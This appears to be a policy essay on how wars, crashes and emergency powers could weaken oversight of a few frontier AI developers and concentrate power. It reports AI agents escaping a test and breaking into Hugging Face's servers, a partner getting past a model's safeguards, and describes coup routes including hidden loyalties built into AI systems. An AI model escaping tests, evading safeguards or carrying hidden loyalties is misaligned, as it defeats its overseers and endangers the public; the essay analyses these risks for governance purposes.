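Congress paid for most of the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was buying. The War Department hid the cost in broad items of the Army's budget, such as "Expediting Production". Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in the war industries, and in June 1943 he asked about the new plants in Washington State. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told him the matter was secret, and Truman agreed not to pursue it. He got a full account only on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

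By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed too much money to hide easily. Stimson and his colleagues briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. The lawmakers then helped get the funds approved without explaining their purpose to other members. When Albert Engel, a Republican congressman, objected in 1945 to paying for something he knew nothing about, the Army took him and several colleagues to Oak Ridge.

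Oversight partly recovered after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put a civilian commission in charge and created a joint committee of Congress to supervise it. But the same law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and that rule still applies.

A government could not hide a large AI data centre in this way, because satellites photograph such sites and nearby residents would notice the power lines. But the government could still classify what a developer trained there and what the model could do, the information a safety inspector would need most.

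### Antitrust law in wartime

In March 1942 President Roosevelt approved an agreement between the Justice Department and the armed forces to postpone antitrust investigations and lawsuits that might interfere with war production. Congress later extended the time limits so that the government could resume the cases after the war. A grand jury had indicted General Electric in 1940 for fixing the price of tungsten carbide, a hard material for cutting tools. The trial began only in 1947, and the court convicted the company in 1948.

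Large companies grew stronger in the meantime. A hundred of them received about two thirds of the value of the main American war contracts between June 1940 and September 1944. These contracts probably helped them more than the postponement of the lawsuits did, since the armed forces preferred suppliers that could produce in bulk.

The government later reversed some of this concentration because it owned many wartime factories. Before the war, Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium. The government sold most of the aluminium plants it had built to two competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, which reduced Alcoa's share of production capacity to about half. A state that built or bought AI data centres during a crisis could likewise sell them to competitors afterwards, provided it had not given them to the developer it was supporting.

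### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows through a ratchet effect. During a crisis, people demand that officials do something, and officials take new powers. When the crisis ends, they give up only some of these powers. The rest persist because officials want their agencies to survive, the groups that benefit lobby to keep them, and court rulings from the crisis become precedents. People also get used to a larger government, so they object less in the next crisis.

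Emergency powers can remain available even after they seem to have lapsed. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control trade during the First World War. In March 1933, President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. By the early 1970s, four national emergencies were still legally in force, the oldest from 1933.

Total spending fits the theory less well. Federal spending rose from about 10% of American output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Higgs would reply that spending is a poor measure, because a government can control a company without spending much on it. But officials also gave up many controls.

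| Emergency power | When it began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal control of the railways | 1917 | Ended in 1920, though regulation of fares and routes increased |
| War Production Board | 1942 | Closed in late 1945 |
| Wartime price controls | 1942 | Mostly ended in late 1946 |
| Wage and price controls in the Defense Production Act | 1950 | Lapsed in 1953 |
| Priority for defence orders in the same act | 1950 | Congress repeatedly renewed it |
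| Bulk collection of phone records after the 9/11 attacks | 2001 | Congress ended it in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it |

Higgs also recognised that a crisis doesn't always expand government. In the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland and most other leaders thought the state should not intervene, and it mostly didn't. The ratchet is therefore a tendency that depends on politics, and this list is too short to show how strong it is. But the list does suggest that powers disappear sooner when they annoy many people every day, since shoppers and shopkeepers noticed price controls while hardly anyone knew about the phone records.

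By that reasoning, a government that rationed chips during a war would probably stop soon after it ended, because companies that wanted more chips would complain. Secret government access to a developer's models would have no effect that voters could see, so it could continue for much longer.

Old emergency powers can also help safety regulators. In his 2023 order on AI, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety test results with the government. But oversight that depends on a president's order can end quickly. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

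### New rules after a crash

The American stock market collapsed in October 1929, but the main reforms came only after Roosevelt and a more sympathetic Congress took office in 1933. By then a Senate inquiry had shown how banks sold bad investments to the public, and its lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, had become famous for questioning bank executives. Later scandals and crashes also led to new laws, usually more quickly.

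| Law | Time since the shock | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, May 1933 | 43 months after the 1929 crash | Companies selling new shares or bonds to the public had to register them and disclose their finances and risks |
| Securities Exchange Act, June 1934 | 55 months after the 1929 crash | Created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required regular reports from listed companies |
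| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt | Made executives certify their accounts and created a regulator for auditors |
| Dodd–Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed | Put large banks under stricter supervision and created a consumer finance regulator |

Congress has loosened some of these rules. In 2018, for example, it exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest parts of Dodd–Frank. But the two laws from the 1930s still require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances, as Anthropic and SpaceX had to do when they sold shares in 2026. If a government or private investor bought all of a company's shares in a crisis, much of this public reporting could stop.

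During the Depression, Congress tightened some kinds of oversight and relaxed others. In June 1933, between the two securities laws, it passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let whole industries agree on prices and wages without facing antitrust lawsuits. Supporters hoped this would save jobs. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in May 1935. A government facing mass unemployment might likewise require AI companies to disclose their debts while allowing them to merge.

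### Whether a few developers are easier to supervise

A regulator with only a few companies to watch can get to know each of them well. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that frontier AI is "relatively legible to the law" because so few firms build it. Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, would regulate those firms rather than individual models. Models change every few weeks, and a legal threshold that covers only the most advanced systems today will soon cover small companies' systems too.

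Governments could also manage to inspect the physical sites. Each American nuclear power plant has at least two federal inspectors permanently based there. With two inspectors at each of the 86 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, governments would need only 172 people to cover almost half of the world's AI compute. But inspectors can't tell what the chips are calculating by looking at them, so they would also need access to the developer's records and staff.

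Mergers can make AI developers harder to oversee. An independent developer that sells shares to the public has to report its own income and costs. If Google bought it, those figures would be combined with the rest of Alphabet's results, and Alphabet doesn't report what Google DeepMind spends on frontier models. With fewer companies to compare, regulators could also find it harder to tell whether one company's safety measures were unusually weak.

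The government's dependence on AI companies is a more serious difficulty. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), eight leading companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the military's classified networks. Officials can punish one of eight suppliers without much disruption, but if only two remained, shutting one down could disrupt military work and would leave the other with a monopoly. Banks have benefited from similar dependence. In March 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might hurt the economy.

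People also move between AI companies and the government. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, used to work for Scale AI, which supplies data to developers. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government's AI task force, was a senior partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Such people understand the technology better than most officials, but they may hesitate to offend former colleagues or future employers. If only two or three developers were left, a regulator would also have fewer independent experts to hire.

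Rescuing an AI developer could make oversight worse if officials had only a few days to agree on terms. In September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to spend $700 billion on troubled financial assets. The plan would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress added a special inspector and other controls before passing it two weeks later. That month the government also took almost 80% of the insurer AIG, but its terms did not stop AIG from paying $165 million in bonuses the following March to staff of the division that had nearly ruined the company. Officials who rescued an AI developer in a weekend could similarly forget to ask for access to its models.

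When there are few developers, inspecting them costs less, but acting on what inspectors find is harder. Governments could act more easily if they set in advance the conditions for rescuing a developer and kept at least one alternative supplier.

### Early access to models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set the main American rule on testing frontier models before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he had delayed an earlier version because he feared losing America's lead over China. The order lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out compulsory licences for new models.

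Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking process, in which officials publish a draft and the public can comment.

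### Export controls against Anthropic

Ten days after the order ruled out compulsory licensing, the government imposed something very similar on Anthropic. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

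The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

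David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the partner had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

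The government's legal authority was uncertain too. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a model questions and get answers, but never see its parameters or source code. Officials had long treated cloud computing in general as a service outside these rules. They could argue that foreign developers might copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but the rules don't usually treat the possibility of copying as a release. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

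At least one company sued on 23 June. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Department soon let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again. Both models were available again on 1 July.

The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which made the action look selective. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February, when it refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American company, according to the R Street Institute. This history doesn't prove that the June letter was a punishment, because Fable may really have been dangerous. Outsiders could not check whether it was,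 because the department had published neither its evidence nor a general standard.

On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model fully only after officials approved this in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the supposedly voluntary system had become compulsory in practice. This think tank is close to the Democrats, but the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, made a similar criticism of the letter.

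Few of the critics oppose such a power altogether. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that courts can review. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

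### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December.

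| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in what the White House calls "unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

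An auditor may be reluctant to criticise a client that chooses and pays it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and it approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. AI auditors face similar pressure, and a shock that left only three developers would increase it, because losing one client could cost an auditor a third of its business.

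### What could survive an emergency

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals for binding rules that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models improve. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

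None of the three would override stricter state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The act is binding, but California's governor can suspend regulatory laws during a state of emergency.

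| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What could happen in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Voluntary, with secret rules | The president could revoke it, or officials could demand access from some companies and not others |
| Export controls | Binding on any company that gets a letter | Officials could block one developer and spare its rivals |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies could delay or abandon their commitments without a legal penalty |
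| Proposals in Congress | Not law | Congress might pass one quickly or drop all three |
| California's law | Binding | The governor could suspend it |

Export controls are the only federal tool on this list that can force a developer to act, and they are also the easiest to use selectively. One expert told Gizmodo that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". In a national emergency, the president could also try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives broad control over foreign transactions. But that law exempts "informational materials", and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it would be an even weaker basis for blocking a model than the export rules. Judges might still be slow to overrule the president during a war.

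Officials could relax oversight by doing nothing, for example if the White House accepted a developer's decision to postpone its audit until 2028 because of financial pressure. The Defense Production Act also lets the president protect companies from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate under approved agreements. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers share information during the Covid-19 pandemic. Frontier developers could use a similar agreement to warn each other about dangerous models, but it might also help them divide up customers.

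### The European Union and China

The European Union relies much more on permanent law. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide sales for breaking these rules. Changing the act takes the agreement of the member states and the European Parliament, so no European president can cancel it alone. But the act exempts AI that is only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a wartime project could avoid it. European officials also couldn't inspect a model in Texas if its developer stopped selling in Europe.

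China's government already has much of the control that other countries might take in an emergency, so a severe shock would change the legal position of Chinese developers less than that of American ones. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the state. The rules do not cover models that companies use only for research. Officials can also intervene abruptly, as they did in November 2020, when they stopped the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The public and the courts have little power to question such decisions.

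### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 tested how well outside scrutiny works when it depends on a company's permission. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers, which host models that developers share. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August.

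About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said a manager had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR.

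The researchers denied leaking confidential information. In a letter dated 8 October, they warned that OpenAI might use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang gave a different reason for her own dismissal, saying OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting and never removed it.

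Three weeks later, 20 Democratic members of the House sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 11 sets of questions. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The lawmakers also cited reports that two employees had warned months before the break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly, and that executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

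OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Companies need to protect their secrets, and disappearing messages would worry many employers. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it, and it relied on employees OpenAI could dismiss without a public explanation. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell auditors. The auditors under the White House Accord will depend on employees in a similar position.

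Congressional committees can legally compel companies to produce documents, as well as write letters to them. The Democrats won both houses in November, so they will control these committees from January 2027. In a war, though, OpenAI could reply that much of the material was classified, and the White House might support that claim.

### Whether a crash would open a window for new rules

Some campaigners see an AI crash as their best chance to restrict the technology. They expect AI executives would run short of money and lose influence, and the press would turn against them. Artists, environmentalists, privacy groups and workers who already object to AI could then join forces, and might win limits on computing power, restrictions on using people's data for training, and laws that make developers pay for the harm their products cause. Even supporters of this idea concede that rules against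 the risks of AI more capable than people would be harder to pass, because the public might no longer believe anyone could build it.

Benjamin Todd thinks a crash would generally make new rules harder to pass. Politicians would feel less urgency if AI seemed to be failing and those who had warned about it had lost credibility. A government worried about unemployment might also want to help AI companies, as Congress tried to help other industries in 1933.

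Past crashes partly support the campaigners' case, but they mostly led to a different kind of law from the one the campaigners want. After the crashes of 1929 and 2008, Congress regulated the banks and markets that had lost people's money. The dot-com crash of 2000 and the accounting scandals that followed led to stricter audits, not to rules about what internet companies could build. An AI crash would therefore most likely produce rules on hidden leases and on chipmakers that finance their own customers. Such rules would help outsiders see how much compute each developer had, but would not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities.

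Public anger may arise even without a crash. Voters restricted data centres in November 2026 while AI companies were still spending heavily. A frightening incident, such as a more destructive version of the Hugging Face break-in, could also create pressure for safety rules. If it happened during a crash, politicians would have a reason to act and would face less opposition from the industry.

Preparation would matter because such periods can be short. The Securities Act of 1933 took two months from Roosevelt's request to his signature, partly because its drafters could borrow from British law and existing state laws. The three proposals in Congress could give drafters of an AI law similar material to borrow. But Trump will be in office until January 2029, and if he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of both houses to override him.

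A war could also end any opportunity a crash creates for stronger oversight. After a sharp recession in 1937–38, Roosevelt's government began an unusually energetic antitrust campaign against large companies. Four years later, with the country at war, he approved an agreement that postponed many of the cases. A conflict over Taiwan could cause a crash and a war at the same time. The government would then probably want chips and military AI long before Congress had finished investigating who was to blame for the losses.

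## What power a few surviving developers would hold

Powerful people are limited by laws and by their need for other people's cooperation. Rulers need soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and citizens who pay taxes, and company owners need staff and customers. Anyone who can refuse to cooperate has some influence, even without a vote. If AI could do these people's work, their refusal would matter less. If a disruption had also left only two or three frontier developers, very few people would control that AI.

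### Why refusal works

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Some soldiers sided with the crowds around the Russian parliament, and the elite troops assigned to storm it refused. The coup collapsed within three days.

Employees can have similar power over a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The company took Altman back within five days. This shows that OpenAI could not manage without its employees, but not that employees make a developer safer, since they used their power to keep their boss.

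People have influence over institutions that need them, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from explicit methods such as voting or boycotting a company. The paper notes that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. It argues that this need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

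AI cannot yet replace most soldiers or officials. Researchers at frontier developers may be among the first to lose some of their influence, since AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. These researchers are also the people most likely to notice if a developer is doing something dangerous.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who helps build such systems could give them a hidden loyalty that would remain after an army or ministry adopted them. Or a few people at a developer could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design against everyone else.

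A disruption such as a depression or war could help all of these plans, though none requires one. Armies in a hurry would test new systems less carefully, and leaders could justify unusual orders as emergency measures. With fewer developers, outsiders would also be less likely to have an AI system good enough to detect the plot. The political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that coups were much more likely in poor countries and when growth was low. A depression might therefore raise the risk in a rich democracy, though from a very low level.

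A coup also needs physical force. The United States has about 18,000 separate police agencies as well as its armed forces, and a hidden loyalty in one AI system would not give anybody control over all of them. Drones and robots still need factories, fuel and repair crews. A small country with a centralised, heavily automated army would be easier to seize. An exclusive lead may also be short, because other developers have usually caught up within months. After a severe shock, however, there might be nobody left with the money to catch up.

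Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup study, argues that constitutional checks were developed to work at human speed. For example, a court may take a year to strike down a regulation, and a government with thousands of AI lawyers could issue a slightly different one the next morning.

### The comparison with oil states

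In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare powerful AI to oil. They argue that governments pay for schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or another resource, have less reason to make these investments. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, other governments would have less reason to make them too.

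Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The United States is still far from depending on AI. Its federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in 2025, mostly from people's incomes. For AI companies to provide 30% of that at the 21% federal tax rate on profits, they would need annual profits of:

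0.30 × $5.2 trillion ÷ 0.21 ≈ $7.4 trillion

This is nearly a quarter of American output, and OpenAI was still losing money in late 2026. A depression alone would not bring such dependence much closer, because it would reduce AI profits as well as wages. The danger would come if companies replaced workers with AI during the recovery.

Oil states also vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore exaggerates by including Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

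The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states, and those who felt safe kept the money. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and use autonomous drones against rebels.

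Democracy seems to offer better protection. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study of many countries in which most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. In Guyana, where ExxonMobil found huge deposits in 2015, little oil had flowed when the government delayed an election and then refused to give up power. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that party politics and credible deterrence may matter more than technical rules for managing oil money.

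AI also differs from oil because a model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one. As long as several developers compete, customers get part of the benefit through lower prices. A disruption would change the comparison most by reducing this competition, since two surviving developers could charge higher prices than five could.

A state that rescued those developers would gain a different kind of power. Stanford CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* summarises a seminar in which the political scientist Lucan Way argued that economic dependence on the state weakens opposition parties, civil society and independent business. If officials decided which companies could use scarce AI chips, an executive might hesitate to fund the opposition for fear of losing access.

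### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which nobody seizes power and AI improves gradually. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so people shape the economy through their work and their spending. If AI did their jobs, they would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers.

Competition would push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Each change would make the next harder to resist, because companies that profited from AI could spend the money on lobbying. In the milder scenario, people would stay comfortable but lose control over where society is going. In the worst, they couldn't afford land, energy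 or food because AI businesses would outbid them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that people would still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute the gains. American spending on retired people gives this some support. They do little paid work, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mostly serve them, make up more than a third of federal spending. However, workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. It is less certain that the owners of AI companies would support people whose work they would never need again. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to matter less if politicians rely on AI to write and interpret laws.

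Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume technology advances without interruption. A war that cut off the supply of chips would interrupt that advance, and employers would need people for longer.

A recession could speed up automation. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all the recent American job losses in routine, middle-skill occupations happened during downturns. Managers may put off replacing staff with technology while business is good, then do it all at once when they have to cut costs. But many of these jobs were in industries that always do badly in recessions, so technology may not explain all the losses.

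| Argument | Does it require a disruption? | What a disruption could change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | No | Fewer rivals, more emergency powers, hasty military use |
| Resource-state comparison | No | Higher profits for surviving developers, more state control of chips |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Slower AI progress, but perhaps faster replacement of staff |

### Whether a weakened society would resist less

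Unemployment makes strikes less effective, because employers can find replacements. A government short of revenue also finds it harder to refuse a rich company's terms. In February 1895, when the US Treasury had almost run out of gold, President Grover Cleveland turned to the banker J. P. Morgan. Morgan's group supplied about $65 million of gold in return for government bonds, on terms that many Americans thought outrageous.

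People who fear disorder may accept rulers they would otherwise reject. In July 1932, with nearly a third of German workers unemployed, the Nazis won 37% of the vote and became the largest party in parliament.

But hardship can also make people fight harder. American union membership roughly tripled between 1933 and 1941, although unemployment was high for most of that time. From 1935 a new law protected unions, and workers found tactics that worked even when jobs were scarce. At Flint, Michigan, they occupied General Motors factories for 44 days in the winter of 1936–37, until the company recognised their union. GM could not simply hire replacements while the strikers occupied the factories.

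A large data centre has far fewer workers than a car factory, so a similar occupation would be easier to prevent. Electricians and grid operators could still stop the data centre from running, and they would keep that power for as long as the developer needed them, possibly long after it stopped needing programmers.

Prosperity can also discourage resistance. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) argues that an AI boom could make business elites more dependent on authoritarian leaders. A crash might reduce that dependence because the leader would have fewer favours to hand out, or increase it because companies would be desperate for a rescue.

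### How disasters reduced inequality

The historian Walter Scheidel argues that severe shocks spread wealth instead of concentrating it. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he finds that over thousands of years, large falls in inequality nearly always followed mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Peaceful reforms and financial crises have reduced inequality much less, according to *How to reduce inequality*, a Quartz interview with Scheidel.

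| Shock | How it reduced inequality | What would differ if the main asset were data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Mass war | Governments taxed the rich, destroyed or controlled property, and gave rights to the people who fought and worked | A high-tech war might need few soldiers or workers |
| Revolution | New rulers seized land and businesses and set wages and prices | The state could seize the data centres and keep them |
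| State collapse | The rich lost property and positions that the state had protected | Whoever held a working site might gain power locally |
| Plague | Workers became scarce and could demand higher wages | AI might do the dead workers' jobs |

During the two world wars, some countries raised their top tax rates to about 90%. Britain's richest tenth held more than 90% of private wealth before 1914 and holds little more than half now. Governments could tax data centres just as heavily, since their owners can't hide them. But a government that did not need millions of people to fight would have less reason to ask the rich for an equal sacrifice.

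Bombing data centres could increase inequality among their owners. If one company owns 20% of the world's compute and a war destroys half of everyone else's, the company's share rises to 33%. Each of its chips also becomes more valuable because chips are scarcer worldwide.

Stanford FSI's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* explains why the 14th-century Black Death helped the surviving workers. The plague killed about a third of the population but left land and buildings intact. In a simple economic model where workers and landowners each receive half of output, wages rise with the square root of land per worker. Losing a third of the workers raises land per worker by 50% and wages by 22%, and lowers the rent on each acre by 18%.

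AI could prevent much of that gain. If an AI system can do a job for $20 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that, even if few workers are left. Scheidel told Quartz that after a modern plague, companies might build more robots and inequality could rise.

A war over Taiwan could cause a chip shortage that makes the few developers who already own chips richer. It could also make many workers harder to replace. If the shortage raised the cost of an AI system to $60 an hour, for example, people competing with it could ask for higher wages.

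Payne (2019), in *Book Review*, points out that many violent shocks did not reduce inequality. Payne thinks that in all the cases where inequality fell, workers and peasants gained bargaining power. If this is right, Scheidel's evidence gives little reason to expect a shock to reduce inequality once AI has replaced most workers, because the shock would no longer make them necessary. It gives more reason to expect this from a shock in the next few years, when governments would still need many people. Iacono (2018), in another *Book Review*, hopes that scholars will pay more attention to peaceful ways of reducing inequality.

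### What developers would still need

Owning the best model does not automatically give a developer power over hospitals, armies or banks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI might design a new drug in a week, but companies would still need clinical trials to show that the drug was safe. The three researchers also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one developer to dominate.

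Developers still need paying customers, power companies and courts, so a developer that used its position to impoverish its customers or wreck the state would damage its own business.

Drago and Laine reply that an economy could eventually manage without ordinary consumers. A mining company could sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a data-centre builder, which sells computing power back to the mining company. The owners would decide what this activity was for. This is possible in principle, but it would require robots that can do nearly everything, including repairing each other. A developer that survived a crash in the late 2020s would need human customers and technicians for some time.

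However, a severe disruption could damage the institutions that Kapoor and colleagues' argument relies on. A bankrupt hospital may replace nurses with untested AI, and an army at war may skip its usual approvals. A developer can also use AI for its own research without waiting for other organisations to change. Slow institutions therefore limit a developer's power over society more than they limit its lead over other developers. If only two developers survived, it would also be less safe to expect good models to stay widely available.

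### A company, a government or a single owner

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes competition and fiduciary duties as checks on companies, and oversight bodies as checks on states. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. Company directors usually owe it to the company and its shareholders, so it protects the public only indirectly.

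| Who controls the developer | Who can remove them | Main weakness in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Managers of a listed company | The board and shareholders | Customers have few alternatives |
| An elected government | Voters and the legislature | Secrecy and emergency powers |
| An autocratic government | Usually only other members of the elite | Police and soldiers can silence critics |
| One owner with most of the votes | Nobody, unless the owner sells | Everyone else may need the owner's money |

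Shareholders can't always overrule the boss of a listed company. Mark Zuckerberg owns only a small part of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Other investors can sell their shares or sue, but they can't dismiss him.

One owner's decision can affect a war. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian warships, saying he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. Some people thought the refusal was prudent and others thought it helped Russia, but no voter or parliament had given him the authority to make that decision.

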